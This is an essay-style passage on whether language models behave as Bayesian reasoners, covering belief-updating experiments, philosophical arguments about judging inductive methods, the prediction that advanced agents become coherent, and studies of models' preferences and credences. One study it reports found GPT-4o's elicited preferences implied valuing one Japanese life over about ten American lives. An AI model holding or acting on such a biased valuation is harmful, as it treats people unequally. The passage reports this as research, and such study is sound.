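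No test could rule out every Bayesian description of a language model. A model that predicts text one word at a time assigns a probability to every possible text, and each of its predictions is a conditional probability from that distribution. In this sense every language model conditionalizes, however badly it reasons. A more useful test is whether a model's updates match those of a Bayesian with sensible assumptions about the task.

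Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, studied more ordinary use by having a small version of Llama 3.1 answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, with its earlier answers in view. Its average probabilities drifted over about the first five answers and then settled. The drift mostly disappeared when the researchers first showed the model five answers it had given separately. Fine-tuning also reduced the drift, with no loss of accuracy. A steady average is necessary for the martingale property but doesn't prove it, as Kim and colleagues note, and it doesn't make the answers right.

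A related test, *Martingale Score* (2025), measures whether a model's initial credence predicts the direction of its updates. If a model that starts at 80 per cent usually moves higher after reasoning, and one that starts at 20 per cent usually moves lower, they may be entrenching their first opinions instead of responding to evidence. But a poor prior can produce a similar result. Someone who gives a 60 per cent chance to things that happen 80 per cent of the time will find that evidence usually raises their credence, even if they update perfectly.

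Gupta and colleagues separated errors in models' starting expectations from errors in how they updated. In their coin experiments, the models often started with skewed expectations but broadly followed the Bayesian rule as more tosses came in. Most of the remaining error came from the starting expectations. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) compared models from five families that had been through only the first stage of training, and found that larger and more capable ones updated more consistently with the theorem.

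The evidence is mixed, but it doesn't support a flat "no". *Everything Is Prediction*, a review, concludes that real language models only partly pass these tests, and mentions that they are sensitive to the order of examples. All the models in these studies are weaker than the best models of late 2026. If the trend with size continues, the newest models may be closer to the Bayesian rule, but that is an extrapolation.

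### Bayesian answers and Bayesian calculations

A system is *as-if Bayesian* if its outputs match those of Bayesian updating, however it produces them. A program that counts heads and tails and then calculates (heads + 1)/(tosses + 2) is as-if Bayesian about coins of unknown bias. It uses only addition and division, with no list of possible biases, no prior and no likelihoods.

Trained networks may use shortcuts like this, or quite different methods. According to *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks*, some Transformers fit a line to examples by something like gradient descent, which makes repeated small corrections. The review describes this as fully compatible with Bayesian behaviour, because Bayesian theory determines which predictions are best, not how a network should arrive at them.

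One study has looked for the Bayesian calculation as well as the behaviour. It builds on *Bayesian teaching enables probabilistic reasoning in large language models* (2026), in which Linlu Qiu and colleagues had models recommend flights to a user over five rounds. In each round, the model chooses one of three flights, which differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price, and then learns which one the user wanted. The user's preferences stay the same, so a Bayesian program can learn more about them each round.

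Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of the same model. One learned to imitate the Bayesian program, including its wrong guesses in early rounds, and the other learned from the flights the user actually wanted. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*. The imitator's recommendations matched the Bayesian program's 84 per cent of the time, against 69 per cent for the other copy. The original model did little better than chance.

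Copying the program's imperfect guesses works better than learning the right answers, probably because data is limited. The program's recommendation gives the model the best guess directly, while a user's choice in a single case is a noisy guide to it because the choice depends on preferences that no one could have known yet. The log-loss argument implies that, with enough data, a model trained on the right answers should also come close to Bayesian predictions.

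Tsvilodub and colleagues fitted simple formulas that predict the Bayesian program's credences about the user from a model's internal activity. This worked for both copies from the middle layers onwards, though better for the imitator. To test whether the models used this information, the researchers altered the internal activity to resemble that of a model that had seen strong evidence for a particular preference, then checked whether the recommendation changed when it should and stayed the same when it shouldn't. They also had an ordinary program calculate the best recommendation from the credences they had read from each model.

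| | Trained to imitate the Bayesian program | Trained on the user's choices |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the Bayesian program | 84% | 69% |
| Agreement when an ordinary program uses the model's credences | 86% | 78% |
| Correct response to altered credences (about 50% is chance) | 77% | 52% |

The imitator uses its credences almost as well as possible, so most of its remaining errors seem to come from the credences themselves. The other copy makes little use of the information it contains about the user. When Tsvilodub and colleagues transferred the imitator's internal credences into the other copy, its score on the last test rose only from 52 to 61 per cent, so better credences were not enough to close the gap.

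The imitator still differs from a textbook Bayesian. The researchers could read its credences in its upper layers, but altering them there no longer changed its recommendation. They also blocked the flow of information so that the model had to carry its conclusions forward from one round to the next, and its agreement with the Bayesian program fell to 56 per cent. Agreement fell only to 68 per cent when they forced the model to gather the evidence from all the rounds at once. The model therefore seems closer to weighing everything together at the end than to updating step by step. In theory both methods give the same posterior, so the difference isn't a mistake.

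The distinction between behaviour and calculation matters when conditions change, though it may not matter to someone who only wants good flight recommendations. The counting program predicts correctly after a million tosses as easily as after ten, whereas the Transformers that matched an ideal Bayesian on sequences of 256 bits failed on longer ones. But an explicit calculation with the wrong hypotheses will also go wrong when conditions change, however precise it is.

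These experiments support the explanation claim better than least squares did, where the matching prior came after the method. The training tasks fix the prior in advance, so researchers can calculate what a Bayesian would predict and compare that with the network's predictions. The experiments help explain why those predictions are good on tasks like the ones in training, but they don't show how the network produces them, so they don't support the procedure claim.

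### Strong reasoning without an explicit Bayesian procedure

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that Alpöge found the proof with Claude, the company's language model. The proof is in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

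Claude has no explicit Bayesian procedure, so the proof of the Riemann hypothesis is strong evidence against the procedure claim. An agent can evidently reason extremely well without doing Bayesian calculations. The proof does not affect the standard claim. The axioms of probability had always required a credence of 1 in the hypothesis, but they gave no guidance on how to look for a proof.

A defender of the explanation claim could say that training gave Claude something like good Bayesian judgement about which lines of attack were promising. This is possible, but the log-loss argument is about predicting text like the training text, which did not include this proof. Testing the idea would require comparing Claude's choices during the search with those of an ideal Bayesian who was uncertain about mathematics, and Bayesians don't yet agree on what such a reasoner would do.

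## How an agent could judge its own method

An agent may update by Bayes' rule because someone built the rule in or because training led to it, without considering whether the rule is right. To find out, it would have to compare the rule with other methods, and it would need a method for making that comparison. David Lewis, who devised the betting argument for conditionalization, described this problem in *Immodest Inductive Methods* (1971). He compared it to consumer magazines that rate consumer magazines. A reader who wanted to use the ratings to choose a magazine would first have to decide which magazine's ratings to trust.

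### Methods that pass their own test

Lewis calls a method of forming credences *immodest* if someone who uses it to estimate the accuracy of every available method finds none better than it. He doesn't think this is enough reason to trust a method. He repeats the example of a fortune-teller who looked into her crystal ball to find out whether crystal-gazing is reliable, and saw the answer "Yes". But nobody can go on trusting a method by which they judge another to be more accurate. If a magazine rates a competitor as the best buy and itself as unacceptable, anyone who believes the magazine should switch to the competitor.

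Coherent credences are immodest under any strictly proper measure of accuracy, such as the Brier score. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.7 in rain and wonders how well a credence of x would do. The expected penalty for x is

0.7 × (1 − x)² + 0.3 × x² = 0.21 + (x − 0.7)².

This is lowest when x is 0.7. By the same reasoning, someone with a credence of 0.01 expects 0.01 to do best.

| Credence in rain | Penalty expected by someone at 0.7 | Penalty expected by someone at 0.01 |
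|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.69 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.49 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.80 |

If it rains on 70 per cent of days like this one, the person whose credence in rain is 0.01 expects an average penalty of 0.01 and gets one of 0.69. Most people would lose confidence after a month of such results. But someone who is certain that each day has a separate 1 per cent chance of rain, much as Ben was certain that his ravens were like coin tosses, will attribute the rain to bad luck and still expect a low penalty tomorrow. A coherent agent's approval of its own credences is therefore no evidence that they are right, because a badly mistaken agent would approve of its credences just as strongly.

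The test is more useful for comparing updating rules. An agent might plan to give a bonus to the best explanation, as Douven recommends, but judge rules by expected accuracy. By its own present credences, conditionalizing would do better, so it has a reason to switch. This is perhaps the clearest sense in which an agent could discover that Bayesian updating is right without already using it. But the agent has to start with coherent credences and care more about expected accuracy than about speed, which was Douven's reason for the bonus.

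Lewis hoped that immodesty might narrow the choice much further. He applied it to a family of rules that Carnap had studied. Ana's rule for ravens belongs to this family, because it in effect adds two imaginary ravens, one black and one white, to those she has seen. Other rules in the family add more or fewer, always half of each colour, and adding more makes the rule more cautious. Using one of Carnap's measures of accuracy, Lewis proved that for any given sample exactly one rule is immodest. Unfortunately, if all the ravens so far are black, the immodest rule is the one that adds no imaginary ravens. Someone who follows that rule, after seeing one black raven, will be certain that the next will be black.

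Lewis thought this so unreasonable that he preferred to reject the measure of accuracy. A critic soon argued that Lewis had set up his equations wrongly and that every admissible rule in the family is immodest, which would make the test useless for choosing between them. In *Spielman and Lewis on Inductive Immodesty*, Lewis still described immodesty as a condition of stable trust. This seems right even if the critic was right about the equations. Under the Brier score, however, all coherent credences meet the condition, so an agent needs some other way to choose among them.

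### The charge of circularity

The obvious way for an agent to choose a method is by its track record, but this assumes that the future will resemble the past. Yudkowsky discusses this problem in *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom* (2008, available on Read the Sequences). He admits that Bayesian updating doesn't solve the problem of induction, and imagines creatures whose priors make them expect an event less the more often it has happened. Asked why they keep using priors that always fail, they reply that these have never worked before, which by their reasoning is an excellent reason to expect them to work next time.

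Yudkowsky's defence is that people should examine even their most basic assumptions using the best reasoning they have, since they have nothing else to use. No argument could convince a listener who had no way of reasoning to begin with, and Carroll's tortoise was nearly such a listener. Yudkowsky says this differs from declaring an assumption beyond question, because someone who examines an assumption might find it flawed and change it, as people do when they lose a religious faith they had relied on to judge everything else.

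This does not justify every circular argument. Yudkowsky gives the example of a sheet of paper that says everything on it is true and that a helium atom has a mass of 20 grams. Someone who already believes the paper will find nothing in it to object to. But if they ask how the sentence about helium could have come to match the atom's real mass, they will find no plausible answer, because someone could have written the same sentence whatever the mass was. Natural selection plausibly explains how brains that learn from experience came to form accurate beliefs, since it would quickly have eliminated animals that reasoned like the imaginary creatures.

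That answer depends on evidence about the past, so it is part of the loop. Yudkowsky accepts this and relies on common sense to tell good loops from bad ones. His defence answers the complaint that Bayesians in particular have something to hide, because every method of reasoning faces the same difficulty, but it gives no argument that would persuade the creatures. A run of failures would make an ordinary reasoner doubt their method, while it makes the creatures more confident in theirs. That looks like a serious fault only to someone who already thinks that failures count against a method.

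An agent that does learn from experience can still test its method without assuming that its whole prior is right. It can make predictions in two ways, compare their penalties on fresh data and keep the way that does better. Elsa, who was almost sure that a fair coin had a 0.4 chance of landing heads, would expect an average Brier penalty of 0.24 for her own predictions and 0.25 for those of someone who always says 0.5. Over a long series of tosses, her average would actually be about 0.25 or 0.26, depending on luck, and the other person's would be exactly 0.25. If 10,000 tosses gave equal numbers of heads and tails, hers would be 0.26. This comparison assumes that later tosses will be like earlier ones, but it doesn't assume that either of her hypotheses is true. She learns only that one way of predicting works better on tosses like these, not that it is right everywhere.

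### The prediction that advanced agents will become coherent

Some AI researchers predict that agents able to change themselves will end up as Bayesians who maximize expected utility, whatever they were like at the start. Steve Omohundro put forward an early argument of this kind, and Yudkowsky develops it in *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, a page on the website Arbital. His version has three premises:

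1. Incoherent agents waste things they value, in ways that coherent agents do not.
2. Strong, general pressure for better performance eliminates behaviour that is clearly worse than some cheap alternative.
3. Once such behaviour has gone, the agent will look coherent to human observers.

Yudkowsky adapts an example of Omohundro's to show that incoherence is wasteful. Someone in Berkeley would rather be in San Francisco and pays $50 for a taxi there. They prefer San Jose to San Francisco, so they pay another $50 to go there. They also prefer Berkeley to San Jose, so they pay $50 more to return, and have spent $150 to end up where they began.

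Several things could push the agent to stop doing this. It might notice the loss and change its own preferences, its programmers might object to the bill, or training might reward versions of the agent that stay at home. The loss of money is enough to prompt any of these changes, even if no one involved knows any theorems or objects to irrationality as such.

Yudkowsky doesn't expect agents to be perfectly coherent, because that would take too much computation. For example, an agent might give a mathematical statement a low credence, then think of a lemma that would help to prove it, and give a higher credence to the statement and the lemma together. These credences are inconsistent, because a conjunction can't be more probable than one of its parts. Yudkowsky therefore predicts only that people won't be able to identify in advance any large incoherence in a highly optimized agent. If people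 can work out that an agent will make a certain damaging mistake, the agent should be able to work it out too, and avoid it.

He also lists ways the prediction could fail. An incoherence might do the agent no harm, so removing it would not be worth even a little computing power. Developers might produce a powerful agent by running a fixed set of algorithms on enormous computers, and prevent it from modifying itself or building other agents. There could also be a better theory than Bayesian decision theory that nobody has discovered. He therefore advises against any plan for AI safety that would fail catastrophically if advanced agents turned out not to be coherent.

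### Objections to the prediction

The claim that incoherence is wasteful relies on the coherence theorems and their disputed assumption that preferences are complete. The AI researcher Rohin Shah objected that even if the theorems are granted, the prediction rules out no behavior. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) summarizes his argument that, whatever an agent does, some utility function gives the highest value to exactly that history and a lower value to every other. An agent that twitches on the ground forever maximizes a utility function that ranks twitching in just that way highest. Likewise, the taxi passenger may be maximizing a utility function that values riding in circles.

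In 2019, Ngo examined whether a better definition of coherence could avoid this. If preferences are about whole histories, every sequence of actions is coherent, as Shah said. If they are about the state of the world at a single moment, the definition excludes some sensible goals. For example, someone may want to write a book that at least one person reads every year for a thousand years, and their success depends on more than any single moment. The taxi passenger also never returns to exactly the same state, since they are older and remember the journey. Beliefs add another difficulty, because almost any finite series of actions looks sensible under some strange prior. Ngo concluded that formal coherence is a poor tool for predicting behaviour.

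One reply is that the definition should ignore details such as exactly how an agent twitches and count only outcomes that matter to designers or users, or that affect natural selection. The taxi example then still works, because the people paying for the rides care about the $150. But the prediction now depends on what those people want and notice, which no theorem establishes.

AI Impacts accepts that there is some pressure towards coherence but doubts that it is always strong enough to matter. The agent has to be able to detect its incoherence, which may be hard if it depends on how thousands of preferences fit together, and the likely losses have to be large enough to deserve attention. The agent must also be able to change its preferences and want to change them for this reason. An agent with circular tastes in fruit might instead conclude that losing money is good, because every exchange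 that led to the loss was an improvement by its own preferences.

Where the pressure does have an effect, AI Impacts thinks it will probably make agents' existing preferences more consistent. An agent that is indifferent to buying a red ball at any price between 10 and 15 blue ones might settle on a price of 12. It is very unlikely to start wanting one exact sequence of red and blue balls, although that preference would also be coherent. This is a good practical answer to Shah's example, and it makes the prediction testable by experiment.

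### Preferences in language models

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) made the best-known attempt to measure coherence in language models. They had 23 models choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They presented each pair in both orders, then looked for utilities that would account for the choices.

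Larger models were more coherent by several measures. Random choices among three outcomes form a cycle, like the taxi passenger's, a quarter of the time, but the largest models' choices did so less than 1 per cent of the time. Larger models' utilities for gambles were also closer to the expected utilities calculated from the prizes. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility just over 60 per cent of the time.

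Preferences, like credences, can be coherent and still be terrible. GPT-4o's choices, for example, implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

The results may depend heavily on how researchers ask the questions. Khan (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, criticized survey-based studies of cultural values in language models for neglecting this. Averaging over both orders of the options, as Mazeika and colleagues did, also makes a model that always picks the option labelled "A" look indifferent between all of them.

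In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) challenged Mazeika and colleagues. A model that would rather save a species in one country than build a library, and would rather save it worldwide than in one country, should also choose saving it worldwide over building the library. To test this kind of consistency, Ajayi and colleagues wrote 100 "ladders" of seven statements, each describing a slightly better outcome than the one before, and had models choose between each statement and 30 outcomes from outside the ladder. A model passed the comparison with an outside outcome if moving up the ladder never made it less likely to choose the ladder statement.

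Across 16 model configurations, the average pass rate was 59.5 per cent and the best was 80.1 per cent. The models nearly always identified the better of two statements from the same ladder. Coherence did not rise steadily with model size. Letting a model reason before answering helped more, raising the pass rate of the smallest GPT-5.4 model from 25 to 58 per cent.

The test is strict because each ladder has six steps, so a model with only an 8 per cent chance of slipping at each one would pass about 60 per cent of the time. The same model could show very few cycles among outcomes chosen at random, where most choices are easier. The test is also lenient in one way, because a model that chose the library over every statement on the ladder would pass without showing any sensitivity to how good the outcomes were. The study therefore casts more doubt on the claim that coherence grows with size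 than on the claim that models have fairly orderly preferences.

Both experiments relied on hypothetical choices. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose between two questions or tasks and then answer or carry out the one they chose. More capable models had fewer cycles in their choices of questions, with a correlation of −0.67. Some weaker models strongly favoured whichever option was in a particular position. Without them the correlation was −0.60, and for a set of occupational tasks it was only −0.25, which could easily be chance. Wang and colleagues prefer to keep these models in, because choosing by position is itself incoherent. That is reasonable for measuring coherence, but it means part of the trend comes from weaker models handling the format badly.

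A more basic doubt is whether these preferences affect anything else the models do. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities to seven models and used them to predict 94 per cent of the choices not used in the fitting. They then had each model write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition, where a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. Entries written for an outcome the model ranked highly beat those written for one it ranked low 51.2 per cent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance.

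The models could have done better work, because urging them to make an effort produced the better entry 77 per cent of the time. Although the sponsor was obviously fictional, the models didn't ignore the sponsor altogether, since their entries got worse when the sponsor's cause was harmful. An agent that maximized expected utility in everything it did, and took the offer seriously, would have tried harder for the outcomes it preferred. The orderly rankings that Mazeika and colleagues found are therefore weak evidence that models pursue the outcomes they rank highly.

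They are also weak evidence for Yudkowsky's account of *why* agents become coherent. Larger models may be more consistent because they understand the options better, rather than because something removed preferences that had led to losses. Testing his account would require models that lose something when they are incoherent and can change.

### Credences in language models

Credences can also be inconsistent across different ways of asking the same question. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether a single degree of belief could account for a model's answers to 16 different prompts about the same case. The cases included patients who might have kidney disease and players who might be the werewolf in a game of hidden roles. Some prompts asked for a probability and others for a decision, such as whether to act given a rule to do so if the probability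 was above one third, or whether to accept a bet that would win two points or lose one. Someone who maximizes expected points should make the same choice in both, because the bet breaks even at a probability of one third.

For the most capable models, a credence inferred from some of the answers correctly ranked cases on the other answers about 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Weaker models did much worse, and they often needed a higher credence to act when the prompt described the action as a bet. This effect of the wording was largely absent in the strongest models.

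A model could also act on information that its stated probability leaves out. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026), Smolin and Wilder propose a test for this. If a model gives a group of patients the same 30 per cent chance of disease, but recommends tests more often for those who turn out to be ill, it must be using information not reflected in that figure. Smolin and Wilder found little sign of this in capable models.

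Consistent answers about a single body of evidence don't show that a model responds correctly to new evidence. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* found that larger models updated more consistently, but that every model updated too little. For example, learning that someone likes social observers should raise the odds that their favourite author is Jane Austen rather than Shakespeare. The researchers compared the change in a model's odds with the likelihood ratio implied by the model's own probabilities. On a logarithmic scale, the odds typically moved 30 to 50 per cent as far as they should have. At 40 per cent, evidence that should multiply the odds by 10 multiplies them by only 2.5, as it would with a learning rate of 0.4 in Grünwald and van Ommen's formula. The models were small by current standards, with at most 14 billion parameters, and the probabilities they assign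 to words may not be the credences that guide their decisions.

More recent models still have trouble when they answer without reasoning first. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) compared models with an exact Bayesian program as they ran a series of experiments to find the true hypothesis. Without reasoning, the models' credences soon diverged from the program's, and their credence in the true hypothesis ended up more than 30 percentage points lower. The three models tested with reasoning came much closer to the program, and one of them, Gemma-4-31B, updated mostly correctly for up to ten experiments. The models wrote down the likelihoods and Bayes' rule correctly, and their remaining errors were arithmetic slips, which a model that can run software should be able to avoid.
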